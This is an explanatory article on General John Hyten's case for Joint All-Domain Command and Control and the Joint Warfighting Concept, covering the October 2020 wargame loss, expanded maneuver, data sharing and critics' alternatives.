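# General John Hyten's case for Joint All-Domain Command and Control and the Joint Warfighting Concept

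## Hyten's office and the two projects he promoted

John E. Hyten is a retired United States Air Force general who served as the eleventh Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military post, from November 2019 to November 2021. In that post he promoted two related projects. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Joint Warfighting Concept (JWC) is a classified document on how American forces intend to fight a major war and what capabilities they need. Hyten argued that the services had to share their data because a war against China or Russia would otherwise move too fast for them, and that a council he chaired should make them do it.

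Parts of that case are still in dispute: what the American side's loss in an October 2020 wargame showed, whether a force built on shared data can fight when its networks fail, and whether central requirements can bind services that design and buy their own equipment.

### The Vice Chairman and the requirements council

The Vice Chairman outranks every officer except the Chairman, but under *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, he "may not exercise military command" over any of the forces. Orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, who direct operations. Hyten described the abrupt change in his own role in a January 2020 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which published the transcript as CSIS's *A Conversation with General John Hyten*. "I'm just an advisor,"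 he said. He had 150,000 people under him on 18 November 2019 and a staff of five three days later.

The command he had given up, US Strategic Command, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. He had led it since 2016. Before that he ran Air Force Space Command, after a career mostly in space engineering, acquisition and operations, according to *Retired General John E. Hyten*, his official biography from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). He had therefore bought and operated satellites and been responsible for the nuclear command network before he began working on how the whole force should communicate.

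The Vice Chairman chairs the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), whose other members are the vice chiefs of the services. In Pentagon usage, a requirement is a formal statement of what a new capability must do. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council* provision, the council helps the Chairman find and rank gaps in joint capabilities and judge whether a service's proposal fills one. It also approves "joint performance requirements", which systems must meet to work together or to fill a gap that more than one service has. Each service chief remains responsible for that service's other requirements. The Vice Chairman makes recommendations to the Chairman and must pass on any dissent from the members. In Hyten's time, proposals reached the council through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a paperwork process that the council owns,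 as the Army War College's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC)* explains.

Hyten told an audience at the Brookings Institution in September 2021 that he carried around a list of the council's legal duties, of which there were then six; Congress added a seventh that December. Two had struck him when he first read the list. One was to assess all joint capabilities and rank the gaps, which he said the council had "never really done". The other was to identify new joint capabilities based on advances in technology and new concepts of operation. He took this as direct authority for the work he was describing, according to the Brookings transcript, *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2021). *New Joint Warfighting Plan Will Help Define 'Top Priority' JADC2* (2020), from the trade news site Breaking Defense, reports that he had made the same complaint at an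 Air Force Association breakfast in January 2020, within weeks of arriving, when he said the council was passive and simply passed along whatever the services had developed.

### How JADC2 and the Joint Warfighting Concept fit together

Each service traditionally built its own tactical network, and an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) describes the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors from every service to a single network. Software would process the data, identify targets and recommend the weapon best placed to attack, whichever service owned it. Pentagon officials compared this to Uber, which uses the positions of riders and drivers to find the best match. They wanted the system because they expected future wars to demand some decisions within minutes or seconds, while joint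 doctrine has commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead.

Officially, JADC2 is meant to give forces a better way to "sense, make sense of and act on" information (Lopez, 2022, *Joint All Domain Command and Control Implementation Plan Finalized*). The name CJADC2 refers to the same effort, with a "C" for "combined" to include allies. The letter was a recent addition when C4ISRNET published *Joint staff developing service wide campaign plan for multi domain operations* in November 2020.

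JADC2 has no budget line of its own, and the Joint Staff told the Congressional Research Service that it did not intend to make JADC2 a formal acquisition program. The services are building it through their own projects, mainly the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (a cloud-like data environment for commanders), the Army's Project Convergence (a series of demonstrations and experiments) and the Navy's Project Overmatch (a network to link ships with Army and Air Force equipment). This makes the cost hard to estimate. One analyst searched the 2022 budget for related programs and found about $1.2 billion, while the data company Govini counted $22.5 billion since 2017, or roughly $4.5 billion a year. The first figure may be low because the Navy's share is classified, and the second may be high because Govini included other agencies such as NASA. Still, the almost fourfold difference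 between the annual estimates suggests that people did not agree on what counted as part of JADC2.

The JWC is a level above JADC2. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed version 1.0 on 31 March 2021, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved it shortly afterwards. The Pentagon decided against an unclassified version, according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef OKs Joint Warfighting Concept; Joint Requirements Due Soon* (2021), so outsiders know the document mainly through speeches and official histories.

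Hyten said at CSIS that a joint concept should state the "capabilities and attributes" that the force needs and leave the choice of systems to the services. Earlier joint concepts had started from the systems and built them into the concept, an approach he thought would always fail. The JWC was meant to drive experiments and later doctrine, and Breaking Defense's *Joint 'Strategic Directives' Set Requirements For All Domain Ops* (2021) quotes him as saying that it was "just the concept and we're still learning with it". At Brookings he said that the United States would not be able to deliver many of the things in the concept.

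Command and control is one part of this larger design. Michael O'Hanlon, who moderated the Brookings event, suggested that JADC2 was a more focused successor to earlier ideas such as AirSea Battle, a plan for joint Air Force and Navy operations. Hyten replied that O'Hanlon had "only about a quarter of the concept". The JWC had four supporting parts, which by then he called functional battles:

- joint fires, or attacks that combine the weapons of different services;
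- contested logistics, or keeping forces supplied while an enemy attacks the supply lines;
- information advantage;
- joint command and control, which in his words "ties it all together".

Hyten called each of them a "battle" because American forces have to protect their own supply and command links and also deny the enemy the use of its own.

### The four "orphans"

Hyten's account of the projects' origins begins in the fall of 2019, when he and Milley took up their posts. Under Milley's predecessor, General Joseph Dunford, the Joint Staff had been talking about "multi-domain operations", or fighting in several domains at once. Hyten told Brookings that it had become very difficult to explain the roles of the Navy, the Army and the Air Force in this. Dunford started to say "all-domain operations" to make clear that the term included the sea, space and cyberspace, but even that was "not quite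 sufficient". The Joint Staff had also written an initial document under Dunford, the Joint Concept for Contested Operations. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, told the staff to build a single joint warfighting concept from it.

Hyten said that when they went through the elements of a joint warfighting concept in late 2019 and early 2020, they found "four orphans", functions that nobody had ever looked after or defined from a joint perspective. Every service needs supplies, data and orders, but none had the job of working out how all the services together would get them in a war. The four orphans became the four supporting concepts of the JWC, and later the functional battles.

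This account is slightly tidier than the one he gave at the time. In January 2020, Breaking Defense reported that he spoke of three "lost children" that no service was in charge of: command and control, logistics, and access to information. He did not include fires, which he put first by 2021.

To assign a lead service to joint functions that had lacked one, Milley gave joint fires to the Navy, command and control to the Air Force and contested logistics to the Army, Breaking Defense reported. The Air Force had volunteered to lead on JADC2. Hyten, himself an Air Force officer, was openly proud of this and said it was "difficult" for a service to take on a joint function. He told a Mitchell Institute audience that JADC2 was "the perfect model" for the other parts, according to Inside Defense.

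Blythe (2025), an official historian, gives the JWC a different origin in *The Long Pivot*. Blythe agrees that Esper ordered the concept in the fall of 2019, after that year's Global Integrated Wargame, and wanted it to focus on defeating China's military, but traces the draft to a project called Theories of Victory. In the spring of 2019, four cross-service teams wrote five-page papers on how to approach a war with China. Participants compared the exercise to a Christmas tree on which each service hung its favorite ornament. That July, the Joint Staff began turning the work into a plan of operations, which evolved into the JWC. By this account, the Joint Staff was also catching up with the services, which had already published their own concepts for the same period, and the JWC had to combine those concepts.

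Blythe's account of which draft led to which probably deserves more weight, because Blythe is a historian of the Joint Staff and Hyten was answering a question from memory. It also fits Hyten's broader complaint. The services had visions of future war before the joint force did, and a joint document that began as a collection of those visions was unlikely to constrain the services.

At Brookings, Hyten also distinguished the requirement from the work done to meet it. Joint command and control, he said, "is the requirement"; JADC2 is the work that the Joint Staff, the secretary's office and the services do to deliver it. He treated hypersonic missiles the same way later in the conversation. The military needs to be able to hit a distant target quickly without a nuclear weapon, and hypersonic missiles are one way to do that, alongside cruise missiles and others. By this reasoning, a JADC2 project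 can fail or change without removing the need for joint command and control. Hyten did not always keep to the distinction. In January 2020 he had talked about setting the requirements "for Joint All Domain Command and Control", and most people in the Pentagon and the press used that name for both.

### Speed

Hyten took office with three priorities: giving his superiors good advice, speeding up everything the Pentagon did, and looking after service members and their families. His desire for speed explains much of his impatience with the council he led.

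Hyten argued at CSIS that the Pentagon designed its processes to remove risk. To do so, it added steps and moved decisions from the officers who run programs up to headquarters. All of that takes time, he reasoned, and a faster competitor will eventually overtake a slower one, no matter how far ahead the slower one starts.

One of his examples was China, which had kept the same economic strategy since 1979 and the same military strategy, aimed at countering the United States, since the mid-1990s. His more pointed example was North Korea, which by his figures had the 115th largest economy in the world but had built missiles that could threaten the United States. He counted nine missile launches under Kim Il Sung, 22 under Kim Jong Il and 67 so far under Kim Jong Un. He thought the number had risen because Kim Jong Un stopped punishing engineers for failures and let them test, learn and fly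 again. By contrast, after two American hypersonic test flights about a decade earlier "didn't quite work", the United States studied the failures for years and cancelled the programs.

Launch counts are a crude measure, and a dictator does not have to defend a failed test to a legislature. Hyten's stronger examples came from his own experience. Between 2007 and 2014, he said, he took part in seven consecutive summer studies on what should replace the satellites that warn of missile attack, and each time the department put off the decision and ordered more study. He also criticized the way the council set requirements for software. It would specify a product for delivery in ten years to defeat a threat that existed when it wrote the specification, he argued, while a cyber threat could change by the next morning. He wanted what he provisionally called "process requirements", which would establish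 a way to keep pace with a threat instead of fixing a product in advance.

Hyten did not want to abolish the council. He had read the acquisition and requirements rules and concluded that they already allowed people to move quickly, if their bosses would let them. His test of success was whether a program manager's calendar for the past three months showed more days in the contractor's plant than in Washington.

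There is some tension between this wish to push authority down and his plan to issue mandatory requirements from the top. Hyten thought the requirements would make it easier to delegate authority. He said at Brookings that if the council defined the joint functions at the outset, the services would not have to ask it for permission at every step.

### Timeline

The main dates are well established, except for when Milley signed version 2.0 of the JWC. Blythe gives May 2021, which looks too early because that version extended the concept to Russia, and in September 2021 Hyten said that work was still under way.

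- **21 November 2019:** Hyten takes the oath as Vice Chairman.
- **October 2020:** The American side loses a wargame that tests a draft of the JWC. The Joint Staff rewrites the draft around a new central idea, "expanded maneuver".
- **December 2020:** Esper's deadline for the concept passes without a signed version.
- **31 March 2021:** Milley signs version 1.0.
- **1 July 2021:** The council issues four strategic directives, which set joint requirements for the four functional battles. This is the date Hyten gave; Breaking Defense had reported his signature in June.
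- **19 November 2021:** Hyten retires, two days short of two years in the post.

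## The October 2020 wargame and what it showed

On 26 July 2021 Hyten told the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, that the Joint Staff had tested the first version of the JWC in a wargame in October 2020. "Without overstating the issue," he said, "it failed miserably." In a wargame, officers play both sides of an imaginary war, with a red team as the enemy and a blue team as the United States. According to Defense News, Hyten said that an aggressive red team, which had studied American forces for 20 years, "ran rings around us" and "knew exactly what we were going to do before we did it".

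Hyten blamed the defeat on a lack of information and on the massing of forces. The draft relied on "information dominance", the assumption that American forces will have plentiful information throughout a fight, as they have had since the 1991 Gulf War. "Well, what happens if right from the beginning that information is not available?" he asked, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *The Joint Warfighting Concept Failed, Until It Focused On Space And Cyber*. American commanders also mass ships, aircraft and troops so that they can protect one another and combine their firepower. Defense One's *'It Failed Miserably'* quotes Hyten on the danger of doing this against an enemy with hypersonic and other long-range missiles: "if you're aggregated and everybody knows where you are, you're vulnerable".

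Some details usually included in accounts of the wargame did not come from Hyten. An unnamed defense official told Defense One that one scenario centered on a battle for Taiwan. Defense One also wrote that the blue team lost its networks "almost immediately", which is a natural reading of Hyten's question but more specific than anything it quotes him saying. Defense News described the opponent as China, while Breaking Defense said the red team imitated both China and Russia. They may both be right if there was more than one scenario.

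In 2021, the Pentagon would not name the game. Blythe has since identified it as the 2020 edition of the annual Global Integrated Wargame, which was called "Global Hunter" that year and was smaller than usual because of COVID-19 restrictions. The rules and detailed results are still classified, so outsiders do not know how the blue team lost its information, or what weapons and bases each side had.

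Nearly everything public about the game therefore comes from one senior officer, who had issued new directives to the services that month and wanted support for them. That is a reason for some caution about the causes he gave for the loss. The loss itself is less doubtful, since generals seldom gain by announcing a defeat. Blythe, whose sources include interviews with Vice Admiral Stuart Munsch, the officer in charge of writing the concept, also concludes that the American side failed to achieve its objectives.

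### What the Joint Staff tested and what it discarded

The blue team was testing an unsigned draft of a new concept, but two news accounts misdescribed what was being tested. Defense One opened its story by claiming that the loss had convinced Hyten to scrap joint concepts that had guided American operations for decades. The War Zone, a defense news site that relied on that story, wrote that many of the Pentagon's "core strategies" had proved futile. Later in its story, Defense One correctly described the test and reported Hyten as saying that the draft was largely based on the older concepts.

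By Blythe's account, the Joint Staff discarded much of the work it had carried over from the 2019 Theories of Victory project. It did not publish new top-level doctrine until August 2023. The wargame loss is therefore direct evidence only about a draft. How much it shows about the way American forces fought at the time depends on how closely the draft resembled existing practice.

Hyten said that the blue team had aimed to do what American forces had done for the past 20 years, but better. This is plausible given the draft's origins, since some participants said that the civilian officials in charge of Theories of Victory could not choose between the services' favorite ideas.

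### Hyten's earlier statements

The October game followed earlier warnings. In 2018, under Dunford, the Joint Staff began a program of global integration exercises, which rehearse a war that spreads across several regions and domains. The secretary of defense, the Chairman and the combatant commanders take part, along with officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. These exercises are separate from the Global Integrated Wargame, a later series that began with sessions at the Naval War College in September and November 2019, according to a briefing from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019).

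By February 2020 the military had held two of the exercises, each built on one that a combatant command was already running. Hyten hinted that they concerned Russia and China. "Oh my gosh, the holes are obvious," he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Gen. Hyten On The New American Way of War*, and added that the military could not fill them with its current way of fighting. One reason was that it could not yet command forces in all domains together.

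Six months later, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Hyten presented the draft JWC as a break with the past (Heinrichs, 2020). Esper had repeatedly asked him for a simple explanation of how the concept was "fundamentally different", and Hyten's answer was that in the future there would be "no lines on the battlefield".

The lines are boundaries that commanders draw on a map to keep the services out of each other's way. A fire support coordination line, for example, helps separate the area where ground commanders control attacks from the area beyond, where aircraft can strike more freely. In desert wars, commanders divided the ground into "kill boxes" and assigned forces to each. Hyten wanted to remove these boundaries so that an Army unit, a ship or an aircraft could defend itself or strike deep into enemy territory.

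In July 2021, however, he described the same draft as an attempt to do the old things better. Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different parts of the draft. It could abolish the lines that governed who attacked where and still rest on the assumption that everyone would have good information.

Abolishing the lines, the most novel part of the draft, would make information more important. A pilot can use a boundary to judge where friendly troops are likely to be, even if the radio is dead. Without boundaries, somebody has to know where all the friendly units are before anyone fires. The proposal therefore depended heavily on the draft's oldest assumption. Hyten said at Hudson that integrated command and control was "the key piece" of the idea.

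Hyten's confidence in August is harder to reconcile with what he already knew. He had seen two exercises go badly enough to expose obvious gaps, and he told the Hudson audience that exercises often prove assumptions wrong. Yet two months before the game, he spoke of the "huge advantage" the new approach would create if it worked. After the game, he stressed how traditional the draft had been and said little about the part he had advertised as new.

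Hyten had changed his mind about information and massed forces, but not about the lines. In the July 2021 speech he still wanted fires to come "from all domains and all services, no restrictions", so that an enemy could not tell where the next attack would come from.

### Expanded maneuver

After the loss, Munsch's directorate rewrote the concept in about five months around an idea called expanded maneuver. Maneuver normally means moving forces into a position of advantage. Hyten applied the term to every area in which an opponent could move, including space and cyberspace, and said American forces had to work out how to "fill that space in time before they can move".

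For units under threat from long-range missiles, this comes down to a cycle:

1. Units spread out, so that the enemy has trouble finding them and cannot destroy many of them in one strike.
2. They combine their fires against a target while staying physically apart. Hyten called this "virtual aggregation", with forces in several domains acting at the same time under a single command.
3. They disperse again before the enemy can strike back.

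A bomber, a submarine and an island missile battery, hundreds of miles apart, could time their launches so that all the missiles reach an enemy ship together. The ship would have to defend itself in several directions at once. The enemy could then retaliate against only one launcher at a time, and that launcher may have moved by then. Hyten said that under the older approach, American forces gathered together both to fight and to survive. Under expanded maneuver, they still combine their firepower but disperse to survive.

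Official writers later called the bursts of combined action "pulsed operations". General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, told Walsh and Huber (2023) in *A Symphony of Capabilities* that Army weapons could create temporary openings for the other services and that these pulses "make expanded maneuver possible". The Marine Corps planned to keep small forces in the western Pacific that could help start the first pulse. Pulsed operations had a much more modest aim than information dominance. Blythe describes it as superiority in one place, which the rest of the force could then exploit.

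Few of the ideas in the revised JWC were new. Blythe traces the approach to existing work on multi-domain operations and on network-centric warfare, an earlier theory about fighting with linked forces. The War Zone pointed out that the Marines were already considering dispersing their units in small boats, and that the Air Force had used F-35 fighters to find targets for artillery. The revised JWC was an attempt to make such methods the basis of a joint campaign.

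The second step, virtual aggregation, is the weak point because separated units need to receive the same target and a common time to fire, and the October blue team had lost its information at the outset. Expanded maneuver can reduce communication from a constant flow to short bursts, but units still need those bursts. Hyten wanted to meet that need with a shared "combat cloud" of data, and with units that could fight while disconnected. He admitted that virtual aggregation was "aspirational" and "unbelievably difficult to do".

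Munsch's staff worked with the Pentagon's research and engineering office to validate the concept's "kill webs", the chains of sensors and weapons that would carry out attacks. This was a narrower test than repeating the whole wargame.

The 2022 Globally Integrated War Game included all the services and close allies such as Britain and Australia. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, the head of Air Force strategy, said its purpose was to see whether the joint force could get better results by coming together in a new way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he called the results promising but would not say whether the blue side had won. This is weak evidence for expanded maneuver, since a better result could still be a defeat and Hinote did not attribute the improvement specifically to that idea.

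### How serious the loss was

Some defense analysts thought the October result was no great cause for alarm, because wargames are supposed to expose faults. Hinote explained the reasoning to The Washington Times (2021), though he was speaking about wargames in general. He said planners are tempted to set up games they can win, but the Air Force did not allow this and was probably harder on the blue side than a real war would be. "You lean toward 'worst case,'" he said.

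Hinote still thought losses mattered. Earlier in 2021 he had said that the "definitive answer" from repeated wargames of a Chinese attack on Taiwan was that the American military would "lose fast" unless it changed course.

Practice may also help explain how the red team anticipated the blue team's moves. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, an experienced red-team leader writes that his players fight the same wars "time and again" and so come to know the weaknesses of both sides. Hyten had drawn the more worrying conclusion that if a red team could do this, America's actual competitors could do it better, because they had more people and probably more focus. They may well have both, but they do not get to play repeatedly against the American officers whose plans they are trying to predict, so the red team's success is an uncertain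 guide to how well they would do.

In *Confronting Chaos*, Dougherty (2021) accepted that American teams lose wargames all the time but called this loss "a very big deal". The JWC was a top priority for the Pentagon, which had spent years developing it. The cause of the loss worried him more. He had helped to write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and he recalled that in all the wargames behind it, information systems had emerged as the biggest American vulnerability in a war with China or Russia. More than two years later, the draft JWC still depended on the assumption that those systems would work.

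Milley (2023) notes in *Strategic Inflection Point* that the Pentagon had already acknowledged in a 2005 joint concept that American "dominance" might not be assured. This makes Dougherty's case hard to dismiss, since the game revealed a weakness that the Pentagon had known about for years and had failed to plan for.

Before the game, Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel at the Mitchell Institute, had predicted a different problem. In a September 2020 opinion piece for Defense News, *A consensus driven joint concept for all domain warfare will fall short*, he argued that the Joint Staff was building the JWC from the bottom up, with each service contributing a part. He expected the result to endorse whatever the services already wanted to buy, and wrote that "if everything is a priority, then nothing is a priority."

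He objected mainly to the idea that every service should be able to strike deep in enemy territory. He feared that it would justify the Army's plan for missiles with a range of more than 1,000 miles, which would cost millions of dollars each, when bombers could hit the same targets for much less and then fly again. The Army might also pay for the missiles by neglecting the defense of air bases, a job it had long underfunded. He wanted the secretary of defense's staff to be deeply involved in writing the concept, and he wanted a review of which service should do what.

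The example favored Gunzinger's old service, but his point about trade-offs does not depend on it. The wargame did not prove him right, because Hyten attributed the defeat to missing information and massed forces, not to the duplication and cost that worried Gunzinger. The rewritten concept left Gunzinger's complaint largely unanswered. Hyten kept the rule that fires could come from anywhere and said only that the military would later have to work out what was affordable and practical.

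CNAS's *Improving Joint Operational Concept Development within the U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) connects the process to the defeat more directly. It describes joint concepts as collections of existing service ideas, so watered down that they threaten nobody's budget. It argues that a draft meant for new enemies that relied so heavily on traditional methods "betrays a rushed product". Blythe's account partly supports this, since he calls the timetable for version 1.0 "arbitrary" and reports that Munsch's team started on a replacement as soon as Milley signed it. However, CNAS relied on Defense One's report of Hyten's speech for its information about the game, so its analysis is not independent evidence of what went wrong.

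If the referees allowed only realistic moves, the game showed at least one believable way for an enemy to defeat the draft concept, which was reason enough to revise it. One play of one scenario cannot establish the odds of losing a real war. Outsiders also cannot tell which of Hyten's two causes mattered more. To find out, the Joint Staff would have to replay the same war twice, once with the blue team's information intact and its forces still massed, and once with its information lost and its forces dispersed.

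### Later versions and the move into doctrine

Version 2.0 absorbed the four supporting concepts into the main document. While working on it, Munsch's team also looked at war with Russia and at competition short of war, on which the military had no joint doctrine. The work on Russia became a Russian version of the JWC in May 2022, and the work on competition became the *Joint Concept for Competing* in February 2023. Version 3.0 combined these documents with the earlier versions.

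Version 3.0 became doctrine on 27 August 2023, when the Joint Staff incorporated it into *Joint Publication 1, Volume 1, Joint Warfighting*. A concept proposes how forces could fight in the future, sometimes with equipment they do not yet have. Doctrine is the official guidance that military schools teach and commanders follow unless their judgment tells them otherwise. Blythe considers the move to doctrine especially important because the concept's classification had made it difficult to teach. The new publication was not available to the public either, according to DefenseScoop's *US military publishes new joint warfighting doctrine* (2023).

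Much of the 2021 design survived in version 3.0. Admiral Christopher Grady, Hyten's successor, said that this version focused on expanded maneuver and on the same four subjects as Hyten's functional battles. The Joint Staff had also dropped the assumption behind the October defeat, at least on paper. Milley's public summary says that "we cannot assume dominance in any domain", but it also calls for "seamless" command and control and "real-time battlespace awareness", which would be very hard to maintain against an enemy attacking the network.

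Milley expected the rest of the military's doctrine to take about two years to catch up. In November 2025 the Joint Staff announced a new course on the JWC, open to combatant command personnel with access to a classified network. The announcement, *Sharpen Your Warfighting Edge* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025), describes the concept as a current guide to force development but gives no version number. In July 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine page still listed the August 2023 edition of *Joint Warfighting*.

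## The case for shared data and connected forces

Expanded maneuver requires units hundreds of miles apart to use one another's data, and the services seldom designed their weapons with that in mind. Hyten's argument for changing this had three steps:

1. Weapons and sensors produce data that other services cannot read.
2. If all that data were accessible, artificial intelligence (AI) could sort it faster than people can.
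3. Commanders could then combine fires from any service and domain before an enemy had time to respond.

The argument starts with a familiar problem in American operations centers, where data arrives from several systems on several screens and analysts type it by hand into another system. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, attributes the problem to requirements that each service wrote for itself, separate development programs and contractors' proprietary designs.

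Hyten wanted to require the military services to share their data. In June 2021 he said that "from this day forward" all the Defense Department's data would be accessible, and that "there can be no other alternative". According to FedScoop's *Hyten signs new requirements to ensure military services make data accessible*, he thought that AI could not become a reality without such data and that the department needed a "real cloud" to store and use it.

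Hyten had explained the last step the previous September. Commanders would bring fires from all domains quickly enough to overwhelm an opponent, but he said, "I can't figure out how to do that without artificial intelligence" (quoted in Bertuca, 2020, *Hyten*).

Accessible data can still be wrong or out of date. A commander who learns that another service's missile is best placed to hit a target also needs the authority to use it, and sharing data does not determine who has that authority.

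### Common standards and the combat cloud

Common standards matter because they reduce the number of interfaces needed to connect systems. Suppose 20 systems all need to exchange data. If engineers link each pair directly, they need 190 interfaces (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If they connect each system to one shared standard instead, they need 20. Adding a twenty-first system would take 20 more interfaces under the first method and one under the second.

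The example exaggerates the saving, because in practice not every system needs to exchange data with every other. It also leaves out the hard part, which is getting 20 owners to agree on a standard and keep to it.

Hyten's rule for shared data was mainly about access. A service could keep its own format as long as others could get at the data and make sense of it. In a September 2020 speech, he described a California company that received data in a format it had never seen. The company adapted its software to read the data as it was, and delivered a working product in a couple of weeks for a couple of hundred thousand dollars.

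Forces would access shared data through the combat cloud, Hyten's term for storage that any authorized user can reach from anywhere. Vergun reports in *DOD Focuses on Aspirational Challenges in Future Warfighting* that Hyten wanted forces to be "fully connected" to it. Hyten told Brookings that there might be more than one such cloud, and that users' credentials would determine what they could see.

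Hyten wanted access by credential to include allies. The United States labels so much information "secret noforn", meaning no foreign national may see it, that even its closest allies cannot freely use its secret network. With credentials, an allied officer could work on the same problem in the same cloud and see only the permitted parts. To make this possible, Hyten said, "I just have to work the credential problem."

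That problem has been hard to fix. GAO found that once officials have restricted information, the label can be difficult to change, even when they agree that it is too strict. The services can classify data but lack the authority to move it between classification levels. Allies also have to trust one another. If Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but not with each other, American officials cannot put them both in the same data-sharing network. Governments have to grant permissions like these before software can enforce them.

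Officials in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office told GAO that they planned to connect existing collections of data, and that there would be no department-wide data repository or integration layer of any kind. This plan fits Hyten's remark that there might be several clouds, but it makes his goal of reaching all information "at any time, any place" harder to achieve.

### Hyten's view of AI

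Hyten set out his view of AI most fully in the September 2020 speech. The Department of Defense's *Ethics Play Important Part in AI Development, Vice Chairman Says* (2020) lists his seven building blocks: algorithms, data, software, computing, ethics, engagement with industry and international cooperation. He called algorithms "one of the easier problems to solve" and said they were useless without the other blocks. He was more worried about software, which he said the department was not good at developing. He suggested small teams instead of hundreds of people writing code for one project.

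The later record mostly supports his ranking. The obstacles GAO described in 2025 were classification rules, incompatible interfaces, dependence on particular vendors and rivalry between organizations, not a shortage of capable algorithms.

Hyten said that the nation's leaders, never AI, should decide whether to go to war, and that once they had decided, the military should make full use of AI as a tool under human control. It is unclear from his reported remarks what he meant by human control in combat. It could mean that a person approves each target or, in a weaker sense, that a person sets the rules and lets software choose the targets. The difference between these two kinds of control grows as the software gets faster.

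### Deterrence

In June 2021 Hyten made his largest claim for connected forces, that they would create a deterrent "nearly as powerful as our nuclear deterrent". He had run the nuclear force, so he did not make the comparison lightly. But he gave no evidence for it, only the reasoning he had set out in September 2020, that an enemy who expected to be overwhelmed by fast attacks from every domain would not start a war.

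Hyten's own account of nuclear deterrence shows the weakness of comparing the network to nuclear weapons. He told Brookings that America's adversaries "cannot do anything about" its deployed nuclear weapons. They can do much more against a data network, which deters them only if they believe it will survive. China and Russia have planned for years to attack this one.

### Fighting while disconnected

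Hyten blamed the October 2020 wargame loss partly on reliance on information, but he then proposed a force that would share far more of it. A force built around a combat cloud might therefore lose even faster.

Hyten's goal was access to the cloud, but an enemy might deny it, so units had to be ready for mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates the aim and limits of a task so that they can act without further orders. In July 2021, he described the sequence to an audience that included a Defense News reporter. A unit starts with orders and rules of engagement. When it loses contact, it acts on the best information it has and "you fight disconnected". It then has to "pop up again", connect for long enough to exchange data, and go back into the threatened area to fire again.

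The phrase "always-on" networks, sometimes used to describe Hyten's proposal, was a reporter's paraphrase. Hyten said "fully connected," which could be read that way, but he did not assume that the connection would last.

This removes the contradiction, but even brief connections need a working network, which Hyten knew was hard to guarantee. As head of Air Force Space Command, he had called American satellites "fat, juicy targets". In September 2021 he said the space budget still showed the same problems as ten years earlier.

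At Strategic Command, Hyten had examined the nuclear command system and become "very, very confident" that it would work through any threat that then existed, partly because it used thousands of miles of copper cable buried deep under five states. But a nuclear commander needs to send a few short orders over well-protected lines, while a combat cloud has to serve thousands of moving users with much more data. Hyten also said that the nuclear system's cables were wearing out and that their digital replacements would bring new vulnerabilities.

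### Dougherty's alternative

Two months before Hyten's speech, Dougherty (2021) argued in *More than Half the Battle* that the Pentagon should stop trying to regain information dominance and plan to fight with damaged networks. His team at the Center for a New American Security had run more than ten wargames set around 2030. The Chinese and Russian teams opened with similar attacks on American information and command systems and gained the advantage in nearly every game where the American team used current concepts. The weaker side, usually the American one, seldom seemed able to recover.

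In these wars, long-range weapons caused catastrophic losses when the networks worked, and both sides struggled to understand what was happening when the networks failed. In more than eight games set in the Indo-Pacific, typical losses exceeded the estimated American and Japanese ship and aircraft losses at the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway combined.

Dougherty called his alternative "degradation dominance." American forces would learn to operate well enough with damaged systems while doing proportional damage to the enemy's. China and Russia would then lose confidence that they could win by attacking networks first. His model was the American military's response to its poor night fighting in Vietnam, after which it trained and equipped itself until night became an advantage.

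In practice, this meant:

- regular training with poor information and broken command links;
- direct links between units that do not depend on a central hub;
- "good enough" targeting against less valuable targets;
- a communications system that translates between existing networks, which he compared to the Rosetta Stone, instead of making them all interoperable.

Dougherty objected that JADC2 was a technical solution to problems that were often psychological and organizational, but he did not reject it. He wanted new command systems to stay among the Pentagon's top priorities, recommended AI to speed up decisions, and, like Hyten, relied on mission command. The two men disagreed mainly about how well connected units would normally be. Hyten assumed that units would be connected and sometimes lose contact, while Dougherty assumed that contact would be poor throughout and occasionally improve.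 A buyer who agreed with Dougherty would choose a modest network that keeps working when damaged over an excellent one that fails when damaged.

His case also assumes that Chinese and Russian forces would cope worse with the chaos because they centralize command more, which is uncertain. The wargames depended on one think tank's picture of 2030. They are good evidence that losing the network early is dangerous, but weaker evidence that degradation dominance would prevent defeat.

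Other skeptics doubt that the services could achieve seamless integration even without an enemy. The Pentagon first promoted JADC2 as a way to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Munoz reports in *Platform integration, commonality challenges hinder CJADC2* that Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for integrating the Air Force's command and control programs, complained that the services had no well-defined "mission thread" to solve together. A mission thread is the full sequence of tasks in a job such as finding and sinking a ship. Without one, engineers cannot tell which connections they need. This objection counts against connecting everything, but it still allows for connecting the systems that a particular job requires.

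### What the Pentagon delivered

The first outside assessments were discouraging. In January 2023, GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found JADC2 still in its early stages, with a strategy that set only broad goals. The Air Force, the lead service, had improved its planning but had "not yet delivered any capabilities", according to Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023). The review came less than a year after the Pentagon finished its strategy, so its findings suggest a slow start more than a failed design.

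In February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024) reports that teams from the Pentagon and industry had delivered it in six months. Hicks called it fast and reliable but gave no figures. She would not say where it was or what it was for, for security reasons.

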